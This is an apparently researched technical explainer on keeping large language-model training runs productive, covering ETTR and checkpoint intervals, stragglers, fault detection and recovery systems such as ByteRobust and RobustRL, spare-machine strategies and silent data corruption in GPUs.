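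If writing a checkpoint also takes 5 minutes, the Young–Daly interval is √(2 × 5 × 108), or about 33 minutes. The ETTR is then

(1 − (5 + 16.4)/108) / (1 + 5/32.9) ≈ 0.70

If the pause is only 10 seconds, the best interval falls to about 6 minutes and the ETTR rises to 0.90. The elapsed time divides up as follows:

| Use of elapsed time | Checkpoint takes 5 minutes | Checkpoint takes 10 seconds |
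|---|---|---|
| New training | 69.6% | 90.1% |
| Repeating lost work | 15.2% | 2.8% |
| Writing checkpoints | 10.6% | 2.5% |
| Restarting | 4.6% | 4.6% |

The machines fail just as often in both cases, but the job with faster checkpoints completes nearly 30% more training. Most of the gain comes from repeating less work after failures, because the job can save more often when each checkpoint takes less time.

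Ten seconds is a realistic target for the pause in training while a checkpoint is saved. During Llama 3's training, each GPU saved between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes per checkpoint. If all 16,384 GPUs had saved the maximum, they would have produced about 66 terabytes. Meta's storage system could store that in 33 seconds at its sustained speed, or 9 seconds at its peak. The pause can be shorter if the GPUs copy their data to ordinary memory and resume training while the copy goes to storage.

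Once checkpoints are this fast, further improvement has to come from fewer or faster restarts. Even with instant checkpoints and no repeated work, this job's ETTR could not exceed 1 − *Fu*, or about 95%, because it would still lose time restarting 13 times a day.

Kokolis and colleagues made a similar calculation for a job on about 12,000 GPUs, the largest they thought could run on RSC-1. They found that an ETTR of 0.9 would require either cutting the failure rate from 6.5 to about 1 per 1,000 node-days or shortening the checkpoint pause to around 10 seconds. With neither improvement, the formula gives about 0.74. Speeding up checkpoints is probably easier than making the servers six times as reliable.

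### Where the approximation weakens

The formula assumes that *u* + *t*/2 is much shorter than the mean time between failures. Kokolis and colleagues compared it with random simulations and found it accurate to within about 5%, even for large hypothetical jobs, such as one on 8,000 GPUs. It is less accurate when failures occur while a job is still recovering from an earlier one, because it counts a full restart and half an interval of lost work for each of these failures.

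For failures at a constant rate, the exact result is

ETTR = *Ft* / (e^(*Fu*) × (e^(*F*(*t* + *w*)) − 1))

On 2,048 nodes with 5-minute checkpoints, the exact formula gives 0.69, almost the same as the approximation. On 16,384 nodes, where the job fails every 13.5 minutes, the exact formula gives 0.25 and the approximation gives 0.14. Both results would be terrible, but the approximation overstates the lost training time.

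Errors in the assumptions matter more for jobs of ordinary size. The derivation has no separate term for detection time, so a lab has to include it in *u*. If each failure in the example with 10-second checkpoints went unnoticed for 10 minutes, the ETTR would fall from 0.90 to 0.81, canceling almost half of the gain from faster checkpoints.

Failures may also coincide with checkpoints, because a file system is most likely to fail under heavy load, such as when thousands of GPUs write at once. A job that fails while saving loses a full interval of training rather than half of one. If every failure happened during a save, the ETTR with 5-minute checkpoints would be 0.56 instead of 0.70.

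The failure rate also varied over time. On RSC-1, the 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days during the study. If each checkpoint took 10 seconds, the same 2,048-node job would have an ETTR of 0.95 in the best month and 0.79 in the worst, even if the lab adjusted its checkpoint interval to the failure rate.

### Comparing published ratios

Meta and ByteDance have both published ratios for large training runs.

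| Runs | GPUs | Published ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest high-priority runs on Meta's research clusters | 2,048 to 4,096 on RSC-1 | 0.85 to 0.9 | Real job records, with assumed checkpoint and restart times |
| Llama 3 | up to 16,384 | over 90% | Useful training time over elapsed time |
| ByteDance's three-month dense run | 9,600 | up to 97% | Productive time over elapsed time, accumulated over the run |

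The figure for Meta's research clusters is partly an estimate. Kokolis and colleagues knew when jobs started, stopped and waited, but they had no reliable way to track checkpoint and restart times. They assumed that each took 5 minutes and that every run saved checkpoints at the Young–Daly interval. With those assumptions and RSC-1's failure rate, the formula alone gives 0.89 for 2,048 GPUs and 0.85 for 4,096, so the agreement with the published range is weak evidence of how long restarts actually took. The estimate could be too high if teams chose worse intervals, or too low because the calculation treats every job that didn't finish cleanly as an infrastructure failure.

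The one-line definition behind Llama 3's figure of more than 90% effective training time doesn't specify what counts as useful training, but the figure still allows a rough check. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, and a tenth of that period is about 130 hours. If the ratio held over the same 54 days, the average loss per interruption was less than 17 minutes, including checkpoint pauses. This is plausible, since automation handled all but three of the interruptions without significant manual work.

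ByteDance's 97% is the highest cumulative ETTR the run reached. The ratio fell somewhat late in the run, when engineers introduced new code for training on long texts and several failures followed. Bad days barely show in a cumulative ratio, because losing one full day out of 90 lowers it by only 1.1 points. Wan and colleagues therefore also calculated the ratio over a moving one-hour window, and this hourly figure fluctuated more towards the end.

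ByteDance's higher ETTR in the table may reflect fewer interruptions on a smaller number of GPUs rather than faster recovery. Wan and colleagues list 175 incidents for this run. If that list is complete and the ETTR averaged 97% over 90 days, the run lost about 22 minutes per incident, which is longer than the limit for Llama 3.

The ratios are defined too differently to rank. Kokolis and colleagues count time in the queue as lost, which matters on a shared cluster but hardly at all for a company's flagship run on reserved machines. The ratio also depends on job size. With the same machines and the same 5-minute restarts and checkpoints, the formula gives 0.85 on 4,096 GPUs and 0.70 on 16,384. A ratio is most useful for tracking one lab's runs over time, if the lab keeps its definition fixed.

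### Slow jobs that never stop

ETTR counts slow steps as productive time, so a straggler (a slow machine or process that makes the others wait) can waste a large part of a cluster's capacity without affecting the ratio.

In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) estimated this waste at ByteDance by simulating how jobs would have run without stragglers. They analysed 3,079 pretraining jobs from January to May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs.

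A profiling tool had recorded when the main operations started and finished in about a tenth of each job's steps. Lin and colleagues worked out which operations had to wait for which others, then recalculated the timeline as if all operations of the same kind took equally long. For calculations they used the average duration, which is equivalent to dividing the same work evenly. For data transfers they used the median, because a faulty switch can make a few transfers extremely long, distorting the average. They also excluded the time a transfer spent waiting for other GPUs to be ready, so that a slow calculation wouldn't look like a slow network.

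If *T* is the simulated time with the recorded durations and *T*(ideal) the time with equal ones, then

slowdown *S* = *T* / *T*(ideal), and share of GPU time wasted = 1 − 1/*S*

A job with a slowdown of 1.25 takes 25% longer than it should and wastes 20% of its GPU time.

By this measure, stragglers wasted 10.4% of the GPU-hours in the study. They slowed 42.5% of jobs by at least 10%. The worst 10% of jobs wasted at least 21.3% of their GPU time, and the worst 1% wasted at least 45%. The overall 10.4% loss is about as large as the loss from interruptions in a run with an ETTR of 90%. A run with both losses would make about 81% of the progress of one with no interruptions and perfectly even work.

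Not all of the 10.4% is recoverable, though. The ideal timeline assumes that engineers could balance the work exactly, which they often can't.

### Why jobs are slow

Slow jobs were usually slow throughout. In a typical slow job, the median step was exactly as slow as the job as a whole, and a step at the 90th percentile was only 6% worse. This suggests a lasting cause rather than brief disturbances. It may also explain why falling MFU made up under 1% of the incidents in ByteDance's separate records, since a job that is slow from its first step never shows a decline.

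Broken or misconfigured machines rarely caused the slowdowns. Lin and colleagues tested this by simulating each slow job again with only the slowest 3% of its workers corrected (a worker is one GPU and the process that controls it). The correction recovered more than half of the lost time in only 1.7% of slow jobs. However, those jobs had an average slowdown of 3.04, compared with 1.28 for slow jobs in general.

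The most common cause was an uneven division of the model. In pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a few consecutive layers of the model and passes its results to the next group. The last group also turns the model's output into predictions and calculates the loss. In one test with nine layers per group, this extra work took more than nine times as long as an ordinary layer. The last group's forward calculation took about twice as long as the average group's, and the other groups had to wait.

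Lin and colleagues found that the last group accounted for at least half of the slowdown in 39.3% of jobs. Giving it fewer layers helps, and Meta did something similar for Llama 3. But engineers can only move whole layers, and the right number depends on the model's vocabulary and the length of the texts it trains on. In the test, reassigning layers by hand made training 9.9% faster but still left the last group with more work than the others.

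Differences in text length slowed another large group of jobs. The training software fills each batch up to a fixed number of tokens, but the time needed for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, grows with the square of a text's length. One text of 32,000 tokens therefore needs 32 times as much attention computation as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens, although both batches are the same size. GPUs with short texts finish early and wait for the GPU with the long one.

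The records didn't contain text lengths, so the team looked for indirect evidence. A long text slows both the forward calculation and the backward one that computes gradients, so the two times should rise and fall together. The two times tracked each other closely in 21.4% of slow jobs, which had an average slowdown of 1.34. The team built a prototype that sorted texts so each GPU got a similar amount of work. It raised throughput by 23.9% on one representative job, but the team hadn't yet tested it at scale.

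A third cause, unrelated to the model, was memory cleanup in Python, the programming language that controls the training. Python occasionally pauses a program for a few hundred milliseconds to free unused memory. Each process pauses at its own time, and every pause holds up the whole job. If 128 processes each pause once for 0.3 seconds, the job loses 38 seconds when the pauses fall at different steps, but only 0.3 seconds when they happen together.

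ByteDance's engineers wrote an option that makes all processes free unused memory at the same step, which sped up one job with 128 copies of the model by 12.6%. Few teams used the option, which requires them to choose how often the clean-up runs. Too long a gap can exhaust the memory and crash the job, so teams that left the option off accepted a slower job in return for a lower risk of a crash.

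Larger jobs weren't noticeably slower than smaller ones. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because the on-call team watches the biggest jobs closely and optimizes them better. If so, much of the waste occurs in medium-sized jobs that get less attention.

### How far the ByteDance results apply

The simulation seems sound. Its step times differed from the real ones by a median of 1.3%. When the team deliberately slowed one GPU at three different levels, the measured slowdowns were 1.16, 1.40 and 2.03, and the simulated ones were 1.21, 1.42 and 1.98.

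The choice of jobs is a bigger concern. After removing unusable records, the team could analyse only 38.2% of jobs, representing 56.4% of GPU-hours. It excluded every job that had restarted more than 15 times. Lin and colleagues attribute the repeated failures to software bugs, but bad machines can cause both restarts and slow steps, so this rule may have removed some of the hardware stragglers. The team also dropped jobs that the simulation reproduced poorly, and slow data loading was one reason for a poor match. The study therefore probably understates how common stragglers were, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, and perhaps also the share caused by hardware.

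ByteDance's cluster ran only training jobs, and its network had capacity to spare. Falcon, an earlier study of a shared cluster, reached a different conclusion. It found that competition from background tasks and network problems slowed training by 34.59% on average, according to *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training going through interruptions. Falcon's evidence on large jobs is thin, with only 27 records from jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs, while Lin and colleagues had 562 from jobs on 512 or more. But the difference in causes makes sense. Engineers should check the network first where jobs compete for it, but on a dedicated cluster with plenty of bandwidth they are more likely to find the problem in how the job divides its work.

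## How labs detect faults and recover from them

If a GPU loses its connection to its server during a training step on 9,600 GPUs, the other GPUs sit idle until the lab detects the fault, finds the server, replaces it and restores the run's state.

ByteDance uses a recovery system called ByteRobust when training at this scale. Wan and colleagues describe the system and report production records and separate tests.

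### Noticing the fault

Health checks are small programs that regularly test a machine's parts. ByteRobust's checks run alongside training without using the GPUs. They detect a serious operating system fault within 2 seconds, a lost GPU within 10 seconds and a crashed network card within 30 seconds. They raise an alarm about a switch only after it fails to respond twice in a row, because network equipment often recovers by itself.

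Meta's research clusters also run checks before and after each job. A check that is too sensitive takes healthy machines out of service, so Kokolis and colleagues tuned the checks until fewer than 1% of successfully completed jobs had a failed one. They also made the checks overlap. On RSC-1, one of the clusters, 57% of PCIe failures occurred without the GPU error that often accompanies them, so a check for that error alone would have missed them. If a node stops responding, its own checks can't report anything, and the scheduler marks it as failed.

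Hardware checks miss some faults, so ByteRobust also monitors the training itself for signs such as a fivefold jump in the loss or ten minutes without network traffic between GPUs.

A few faults don't require a restart. While Meta was bringing RSC-1 into service, bad links reduced the network's bandwidth by 50% to 75%. The clusters now use adaptive routing, in which switches send data around slow or faulty links. In a test on 512 GPUs with deliberately introduced link errors, bandwidth was much higher with adaptive routing than without it.

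### Finding the faulty machine

A lost GPU is an easy case because the check that detects it also identifies its server. ByteRobust stops the job, removes the server and blocks it from returning.

Many errors don't point to a particular machine, so ByteRobust tries a series of remedies. If the logs show an ordinary programming error, it restores an earlier version of the code. Otherwise it pauses training to test the GPUs, the connections inside each machine and the connections between machines. If everything passes, it treats the fault as transient and restarts the job on the same machines. If the job fails again, it restores an earlier version of the code.

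Simple remedies often worked in production. Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, removing machines flagged by health checks resolved 32.5% of failures. Restarting without any change resolved another 22.7%, and rolling back the code resolved 9.2%.

A hang is harder to trace because no process reports an error. ByteRobust collects a stack trace, which lists the functions a process is running, from each process. Most healthy processes should be at the same point, so ByteRobust groups identical traces and treats the small groups as suspect. In one example, most machines had gone on to combine their gradients, while four machines in one pipeline were stuck exchanging data. ByteRobust would evict all four rather than identify which one caused the hang.

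Evicting a whole pipeline group removes good machines along with bad ones. In a 9,600-GPU job, the group has eight machines, and usually only one or two are faulty. But seven healthy machines would have to sit idle for almost three hours to waste as much computing as one minute of downtime for the whole job. In one production case, ByteRobust evicted six machines after a hang, and training resumed on replacements. Engineers then needed several days of stress tests to establish that two of the six had defective GPUs.

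If none of this works, ByteRobust runs a smaller version of the training job on separate groups of machines, then regroups the machines and runs it again. With machines numbered from 0, the first round puts machine *x* in group ⌊*x*/*m*⌋, where *m* is the group size and the brackets mean rounding down. The second puts it in group *x* mod *n*, the remainder after dividing *x* by the number of groups, *n*. For example, 24 machines can form six groups of four. If group 3 (machines 12 to 15) fails in the first round and group 1 (machines 1, 7, 13 and 19) fails in the second, machine 13 is the only one that was in both failing groups.

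The method gives a single answer if *m* is no larger than *n*, only one machine is faulty, and the fault appears in both rounds, which an intermittent fault may not do. In production, 1.2% of failures in the 19 large jobs needed this method.

### Servers that keep failing

A health check shows only a machine's current condition, and some servers pass their checks but still crash one job after another. Meta calls them lemon nodes. They can cause a disproportionate share of failures, because a node that has just crashed a job is free to receive the next one.

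Kokolis and colleagues looked for lemon nodes in 28 days of records. Seven signals were the most useful:

- the number of jobs whose users had excluded the node
- the number of different GPU error codes it had produced
- the number of repair tickets
- how often the scheduler had taken it out of service
- how many multi-node jobs it had caused to fail
- how many single-node jobs had failed on it
- its failure rate on single-node jobs

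The team set thresholds for these signals by hand. Researchers had excluded many nodes from at least one job, but their exclusions were a poor guide to which nodes failed. This is a good reason not to leave the identification of faulty nodes to researchers, who see only their own failed jobs and may blame a working machine.

The method identified 40 lemon nodes, 24 on RSC-1 and 16 on RSC-2. More than 85% of them then failed a hardware or system test. The most common causes were GPUs (28%), main memory (21%) and PCIe connections (15%).

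The 24 nodes made up only 1.2% of RSC-1. But a 512-GPU job needs 64 nodes, and if the scheduler chose them at random, the job would have had a 54% chance of including at least one of the 24. This helps explain why removing so few machines could have had a large effect. Meta reports that the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs fell from 14% to 4%.

The evidence for lemon detection comes from production, but it compares failure rates before and after the change, without a control group. Meta also fixed drivers and added health checks during the 11 months of the study, so lemon detection may not account for all of the improvement. Kokolis and colleagues also claim that it can improve the completion rate of large jobs by over 30%. The published failure rates don't support that number, because they imply a rise in completions from 86% to 96%, which is an improvement of about 12%.

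### Replacing the machine and restoring its work

After evicting a server, a lab can put the whole job back in the queue, but every machine then has to set up its software again. Keeping hot spares, which ByteDance calls warm standbys, is faster. These machines have already passed their checks and loaded the job's software, so one can replace the evicted server without the other machines repeating their setup.

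ByteRobust estimates how many spares it needs from the binomial distribution. If each of *N* machines has a probability *p* of failing on a given day, the probability of exactly *k* failures is

P(*k*) = [*N*! / (*k*!(*N* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *k*)

ByteRobust keeps enough spare machines to cover failures 99% of the time. At RSC-1's failure rate, a job on 1,024 nodes would average 6.7 failures a day and would need 13 spares, equal to only 1.3% of its machines, to get through 99% of days without waiting for a repair. ByteDance estimated that a 1,024-machine test would need four spares.

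ByteRobust's calculation of how many spare machines to keep doesn't account for a broken switch, which can remove 32 machines at once. If a switch breaks, ByteRobust uses the spares it has and requests the rest from the scheduler. In tests with simulated evictions on up to 16,384 GPUs, including some switch failures, restarting with spares was up to 10.87 times as fast as requeueing the job.

The new machine also needs the run's state, which is slow to save to remote storage and slow to load from it. An in-memory checkpoint is instead kept in a server's ordinary memory. It disappears if that server fails, so ByteRobust keeps a second copy on a server outside the first one's pipeline and other parallel groups. Otherwise, evicting a whole group after a hang could remove both copies.

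ByteRobust makes these copies during gaps in the network traffic of normal training. In a test on 16,384 GPUs with a 256-billion-parameter model, it saved after every step and paused training for 0.02 seconds each time. A standard method that stops training while it writes the checkpoint paused it for 13 seconds. When saving every step, ByteRobust kept MFU at 99% of its level without checkpoints, and the slower method cut it to 43%. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody would use the slower method that often. But saving every step means that a failure usually requires repeating about one step of training instead of many minutes.

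The next table combines two sets of production records. The incident counts cover 778,135 training jobs of all sizes over three months. The recovery times come from two jobs on 9,600 GPUs and are measured from the end of the search for the fault to a successful restart.

| Symptom | Incidents in three months | Mean recovery | Longest recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA error (a failed GPU operation) | 19,968 | 93 seconds | 10 minutes |
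| Planned code or data change | 9,582 | 57 seconds | 64 seconds |
| InfiniBand network error | 1,599 | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Error in HDFS, the remote file system | 1,104 | 58 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Operating system crash | 203 | 109 seconds | 2 minutes |
| GPU memory error | 188 | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Invalid number (NaN) in the results | 148 | 71 minutes | 2 hours |
| GPU unavailable | 76 | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |

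No recovery time has been published for the 5,506 hangs in the incident records. The 10-second recoveries look too short, since even a planned change that replaced no machines took about a minute. Ten seconds is the interval between ByteRobust's GPU checks, so these entries may measure something other than a full restart.

Most of the times in the table are much shorter than the roughly 22 minutes per incident implied by the dense run's ETTR of 97%. Detection time, hangs and repeated work could explain part of the difference, and a few invalid-number incidents of over an hour each would raise the average considerably. The table therefore shows how fast ByteRobust recovers after it selects a response, which is only part of the time lost to a fault.

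### Spares inside a 72-GPU rack

At Prometheus, 8 of every 72 GPUs (11%) are hot spares, a far larger share than ByteDance's four in 1,024 machines. Each rack needs its own spares because a replacement GPU has to be in the same NVLink domain as the GPUs it works with.

Idle GPUs do no training, so the remaining 64 have to make up for them. If those 64 run at the same speed, the job does the same total work only if its ETTR rises by a factor of 72/64, or 1.125, for example from 0.70 to 0.79. If the ETTR was already above 0.89, no improvement would be enough, because ETTR can't exceed 1.

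A job that uses all 72 GPUs in a rack also needs spares, though, because it can't use a rack with even one broken GPU. Engineers at Meta compare ways of providing spares in *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026), which models a training cluster of 1,024 racks in four zones, or 73,728 GPUs. Each rack holds 36 trays with two GPUs each. They assume that a tray fails once in 20,000 hours on average, that a fault disabling the whole rack occurs once in 10,000 hours, and that repairs take 24 hours. In the model, the job saves a checkpoint every 250 seconds, detects a fault in 60 seconds and restarts in 6 minutes.

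With these numbers, if a job needs all 72 GPUs in each rack, about 4% of racks are under repair at any moment. Because that share varies, the model reserves 8.6% of the cluster as whole spare racks. If each rack instead has eight spare GPUs, it can lose up to four trays and keep working, so the cluster needs far fewer spare racks.

| | No spares inside racks | Eight spare GPUs in each rack |
|---|---|---|
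| Spare GPUs inside racks | 0% | 11.1% |
| Spare racks, as a share of all GPUs | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Share of all GPU time spent on productive work | 68.8% | 68.5% |
| Extra speed from redistributed power | none | 3.4% |
| Goodput, in equivalent GPUs | 59,821 | 61,134 |

Spare GPUs inside racks increase goodput by about 2% because leaving them idle frees power for the other GPUs, which then run faster. Without this effect, the spares would lower goodput by about 1%.

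The choice of spares also matters less than the restart time. If one job used all the working racks in the first option, it would fail about every 34 minutes, and its ETTR would be 0.76 by the exact formula. Counting the 8.6% of GPUs held as spares as idle lowers this to 0.70, close to the model's 68.8%. Cutting the restart from 6 minutes to 2 would raise it to 0.79, a much bigger gain than the 2% from rack spares.

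Quirk and colleagues checked their equations against a simulator, and the two results for the share of productive time differed by less than 1%. The simulator used the same assumptions as the equations, so this confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that a real cluster would behave this way. The best option also depends on the assumptions, since spares inside racks stop being worthwhile if repairs are fast enough.

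### Continuing with fewer copies

Even with a spare ready, a synchronous job stops completely while the spare joins. But if the job trains many copies of the model, each copy can calculate its gradients without the others. The job can then drop a failed copy, average the gradients of the rest and continue. When the failed copy returns, it receives the current parameters from the others.

Suppose 16,384 GPUs train 128 copies of a model, each spread over 128 GPUs, and one GPU fails. Stopping the whole job for 10 minutes would lose 2,731 GPU-hours. If the job instead pauses for 30 seconds to remove the failed copy and runs without it for an hour, it loses about 265 GPU-hours, but each training step during that hour uses slightly less data.

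The 30-second pause still stops every GPU, and on a large enough cluster such pauses take up much of the time. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that avoids these pauses by dividing the chips into groups that train semi-independently. Each group has its own model and never waits for the others.

The system builds on DiLoCo, in which *M* groups each train separately for *H* steps. Let *θ* be the parameters they all started with and *θ*ᵢ the parameters that group *i* has reached. The average change is

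Δ = (1/*M*) × [(*θ* − *θ*₁) + (*θ* − *θ*₂) + … + (*θ* − *θ*ₘ)]

A second optimizer uses Δ as a gradient to update the shared parameters, which are then sent back to every group. In the original DiLoCo, all the groups still had to wait for each other at this point.

Decoupled DiLoCo removes that wait. It splits the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one per step in the background, so each fragment is updated every 24 steps. A program on ordinary processors combines the fragments from whichever groups have sent them. It can proceed with just one group, but it waits briefly for others if this won't delay training. Groups that have processed more data count for more in the average. A failed group is left out of the average until it returns.

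Douillard and colleagues simulated how this would work on clusters far larger than their own. Goodput here is the share of the cluster's time spent on useful steps, and missing chips count as a loss.

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole job stops after a failure | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| One synchronous group that continues with fewer copies | 88% | 58% | 40% |
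| 8 semi-independent groups | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 semi-independent groups | 99% | 93% | 86% |

The simulation assumes that each chip causes an interruption once a year, or one every 13 seconds across 2.4 million chips. This is a harsh assumption, as Llama 3's training had one unexpected interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours, or nearly six years per GPU. At Llama 3's rate, 2.4 million chips would cause interruptions about as often as 415,000 do in the simulation. The simulated goodput for 300,000 to 600,000 chips is 69% to 80% with one group and 96% to 98% with 16. Decoupled DiLoCo would still have a clear advantage, but not twice the goodput.

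To test model quality, the team trained real models on much smaller clusters while simulating the failures of a large one. The main test trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, using eight groups and the failures expected on 1.2 million chips. The model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.6 on vision benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary synchronous training without failures. These differences are small enough to be noise, since scores on individual benchmarks varied by more than that between runs, in both directions.

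Quality suffers if the groups become too independent. In a separate test with two generations of TPUs running at different speeds, when the program that combines the fragments didn't wait briefly for slower groups, the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 25.7 and the text score from 54.4 to 51.4. With the short wait, the scores were 37.0 and 55.3.

These results are encouraging, but none of the main quality tests used the setting that had 86% goodput, which combined 16 groups with the failures of 2.4 million chips. The largest model compared with ordinary training had 9 billion parameters. A lab planning to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would be relying on the trend continuing.

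### Recovery in reinforcement learning

ByteRobust's fault detection relies on the processes in a job all doing much the same thing. In reinforcement learning, a healthy GPU may sit idle for minutes while a sandbox runs the model's code, so a system that flags idle GPUs could raise a false alarm. A lab could avoid this by raising an alarm only when every GPU is idle, but then a broken training machine might go unnoticed until the slowest attempt at a task finishes.

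*RobustRL* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses separate rules to detect failures in training and generating machines. A training machine counts as failed if it does no arithmetic for five minutes during a training phase. If a generating machine produces no tokens for 60 seconds, RobustRL contacts it directly and treats it as failed only if it doesn't respond.

RobustRL then restarts only the part that failed. If a training machine breaks, a generating machine takes its place while the other generators continue their attempts, and a new machine joins the generators later. The lab doesn't need idle spares, but it needs the same type of machine for both tasks, in one data centre. If a generating machine breaks, the other generators take over its unfinished attempts, which RobustRL has saved elsewhere. The replacement machine then copies the current parameters from any generator that has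 them.

RobustRL also saves a checkpoint after every step, which keeps the training machines from falling behind the generators after a restart. Each save causes a pause of about 3 seconds, which is minor when a step takes minutes. In a test with checkpoints only every five steps, a failure left the model learning from attempts that no longer matched its parameters, and its scores improved more slowly.

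The main tests used 128 GPUs and trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and software tasks. The researchers made a training machine fail every 10 steps. On the 8-billion-parameter mathematics task, RobustRL had an ETTR of over 80%, compared with 60% for ByteRobust. Across the tests, training times were 8.4% to 17.4% shorter with RobustRL.

Chen and colleagues describe these as stress tests, since machines fail far less often in practice. They cite one interruption every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs at Meta, which works out to one every 234 hours on 128 GPUs. A 10-hour test with 10 failures therefore had more than 200 times that rate. At one failure in 50 steps, RobustRL saved only about 2% of the training time, which the team doesn't consider substantial. The comparison also used a version of ByteRobust without its machine replacement. The results support restarting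 only the failed part when failures are frequent, but a small lab would probably see little benefit.

RobustRL can save the record of an attempt but can't restore a sandbox that has crashed. By then the model may have edited files, installed software and started programs. Repeating its commands isn't safe, because a command may have a different effect the second time. Starting the attempt again is safe but slow. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median attempt took 461 seconds, and that generating attempts took 48.7% longer when 1% of sandbox actions failed.

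Belayer saves the sandbox's files and running programs together with the text the model has processed. All three have to come from the same moment, between two actions. Otherwise the text might record an edit to a file that the restored sandbox still has in its old form.

Saving a sandbox means freezing it, so Belayer tries to do this while the model is writing its next response. After each action, it compares the expected benefit of saving with the delay that the save is likely to cause if it outlasts the model's response. The expected benefit is *p* × *C*, where *p* is the chance of a failure in the next step and *C* is the time needed to redo the work since the last save. With a 0.5% chance of failure and 400 seconds of unsaved work, the expected benefit is 2 seconds, so Belayer would save the sandbox if it expected a delay of 2 seconds or less.

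It also speeds up recovery when the program that generates text crashes. A second copy waits on the same GPU to take over. A separate process holds the model's parameters, so they can survive the crash and the second copy doesn't have to load them again. This works only if the GPU itself is working properly. In 48 of 58 reports of crashes and hangs in such software, Zhou and colleagues found no sign that the fault involved the parameters or the main block of memory reserved for generation.

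In tests on up to 32 GPUs, Belayer restored a crashed generating program up to 42 times as fast as a full restart, and recovered from sandbox failures 1.5 to 3.5 times as fast as the baseline. When nothing failed, training times on the mathematics tasks with and without Belayer differed by only about 1%. The team managed to reproduce 8 of the 17 real software bugs it tried, and Belayer recovered from all 8. Some of the others needed larger clusters or different hardware, so it is still unclear how well Belayer handles faults that appear only at scale.

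## Faults that corrupt results without stopping a job

ByteRobust and similar recovery systems respond to symptoms such as a crash, a hang or an invalid number. A fault that only changes a job's results may produce no symptom. The job finishes, nobody reruns it, and researchers use its results to decide what to do next.

When a fault corrupts a job's results, the loss can be much larger than the job itself. Hugging Face used small tests of about 288 GPU-hours each to help design SmolLM3, whose final run used 276,480 GPU-hours. A crash would have wasted at most one test's GPU-hours, but a wrong result might have led the team to use a worse design in a run almost 1,000 times as large.

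Any checkpoint saved after such a fault contains the damage, so a system that keeps only its latest checkpoint has no sound copy to return to, however often it saves. The lab needs older checkpoints and has to work out how far back to go.

### How one wrong number spreads

Silent data corruption often starts with a small defect in a chip, such as a manufacturing flaw that tests missed or a circuit that has worn out. Many defects cause errors only at certain temperatures or loads. Error-correcting codes protect numbers in memory and on the network, but they can't detect that a chip calculated the wrong number.

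The damage depends on which bit is wrong. BF16, a common number format in training, has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the number's scale) and seven for the mantissa (which sets its digits). Suppose a job trains 128 copies of a model, and a GPU running one copy flips a single bit in a gradient value that should be 0.01.

| Flipped bit | Wrong value | Change in the average over 128 copies |
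|---|---|---|
| Last bit of the mantissa | 0.01007 | 0.0000005 |
| Third-lowest bit of the exponent | 0.16 | 0.0012 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 3.4 × 10³⁶ | 2.7 × 10³⁴ |

Averaging gradients over *N* copies of the model reduces an error of *e* in one copy's gradient to *e*/*N*, but spreads it to every GPU. All the copies then make the same wrong update and stay identical, so comparing them afterwards does not reveal the error. From the next step on, the healthy GPUs calculate gradients correctly, but for a model whose weights are slightly wrong.

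The first error in the table is about the size of ordinary rounding, and the last is so large that the training software will probably detect it. The middle one is harder to deal with. If the correct average is also 0.01, the error makes it 12% too large. That hardly matters if it happens once, but a defective chip may repeat the error for weeks.

### Tests on faulty machines

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 nodes that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they calculated wrong results. Some began to fail only after customers had used them for training.

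The team paired each faulty node with a healthy one and trained the same model on both. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, so any two healthy nodes produced identical results. Any difference between the results from a pair therefore came from the defect.

The first experiment compared the results of individual calculations within the model's layers. After each comparison, the team overwrote the faulty node's results with the correct ones so that errors couldn't build up. Three nodes made no errors in this test. On the worst node, 2.9% of the values from one type of calculation were wrong, while three other nodes got fewer than one value in a billion wrong. The errors tended to come in bursts. At the worst moment on one node, the wrong values were off by an average of more than 100 times the correct value.

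The second experiment let errors build up within a training step, then corrected the model's parameters before the next step. The resulting gradients were surprisingly accurate, with errors never exceeding 2% of the gradient's size on 12 of the 15 nodes and reaching 5.1% on the worst node.

Checking for errors also changed how often they occurred. One node rarely produced errors when Ma and colleagues checked every calculation, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they checked only once per step. They think the extra checks left the chips less busy and therefore less likely to fail. A diagnostic program that slows a machine down could miss a fault for the same reason.

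In the third experiment, the team stopped correcting errors. During pretraining, the loss on every faulty node stayed nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, even as the models' parameters drifted apart. One pair of models matched exactly until step 450 and then quickly diverged. Most of the models drifted at similar rates, although some nodes made far more errors than others. This suggests that once an error has slightly changed the course of training, the two models keep diverging even without further errors.

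Different parameters don't necessarily make a worse model, since changing the order of the training data also changes them. The team therefore fine-tuned Mistral 7B on sets of multiple-choice questions and compared the scores. On one set, CosmosQA, the model trained on a healthy node scored 90.8%, and a second healthy run with the data in a different order scored 89.5%. Models from most of the faulty nodes scored within a point of 90.8%, but one scored zero because its loss jumped too close to the end of training to recover. Models trained on that same node scored normally on two other sets of questions.

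A score of zero is easy to spot, but if the same fault had lowered a model's score by three points, a researcher would probably have blamed the idea under test. None of the published CosmosQA results shows such a drop, but 15 nodes are too few to rule one out.

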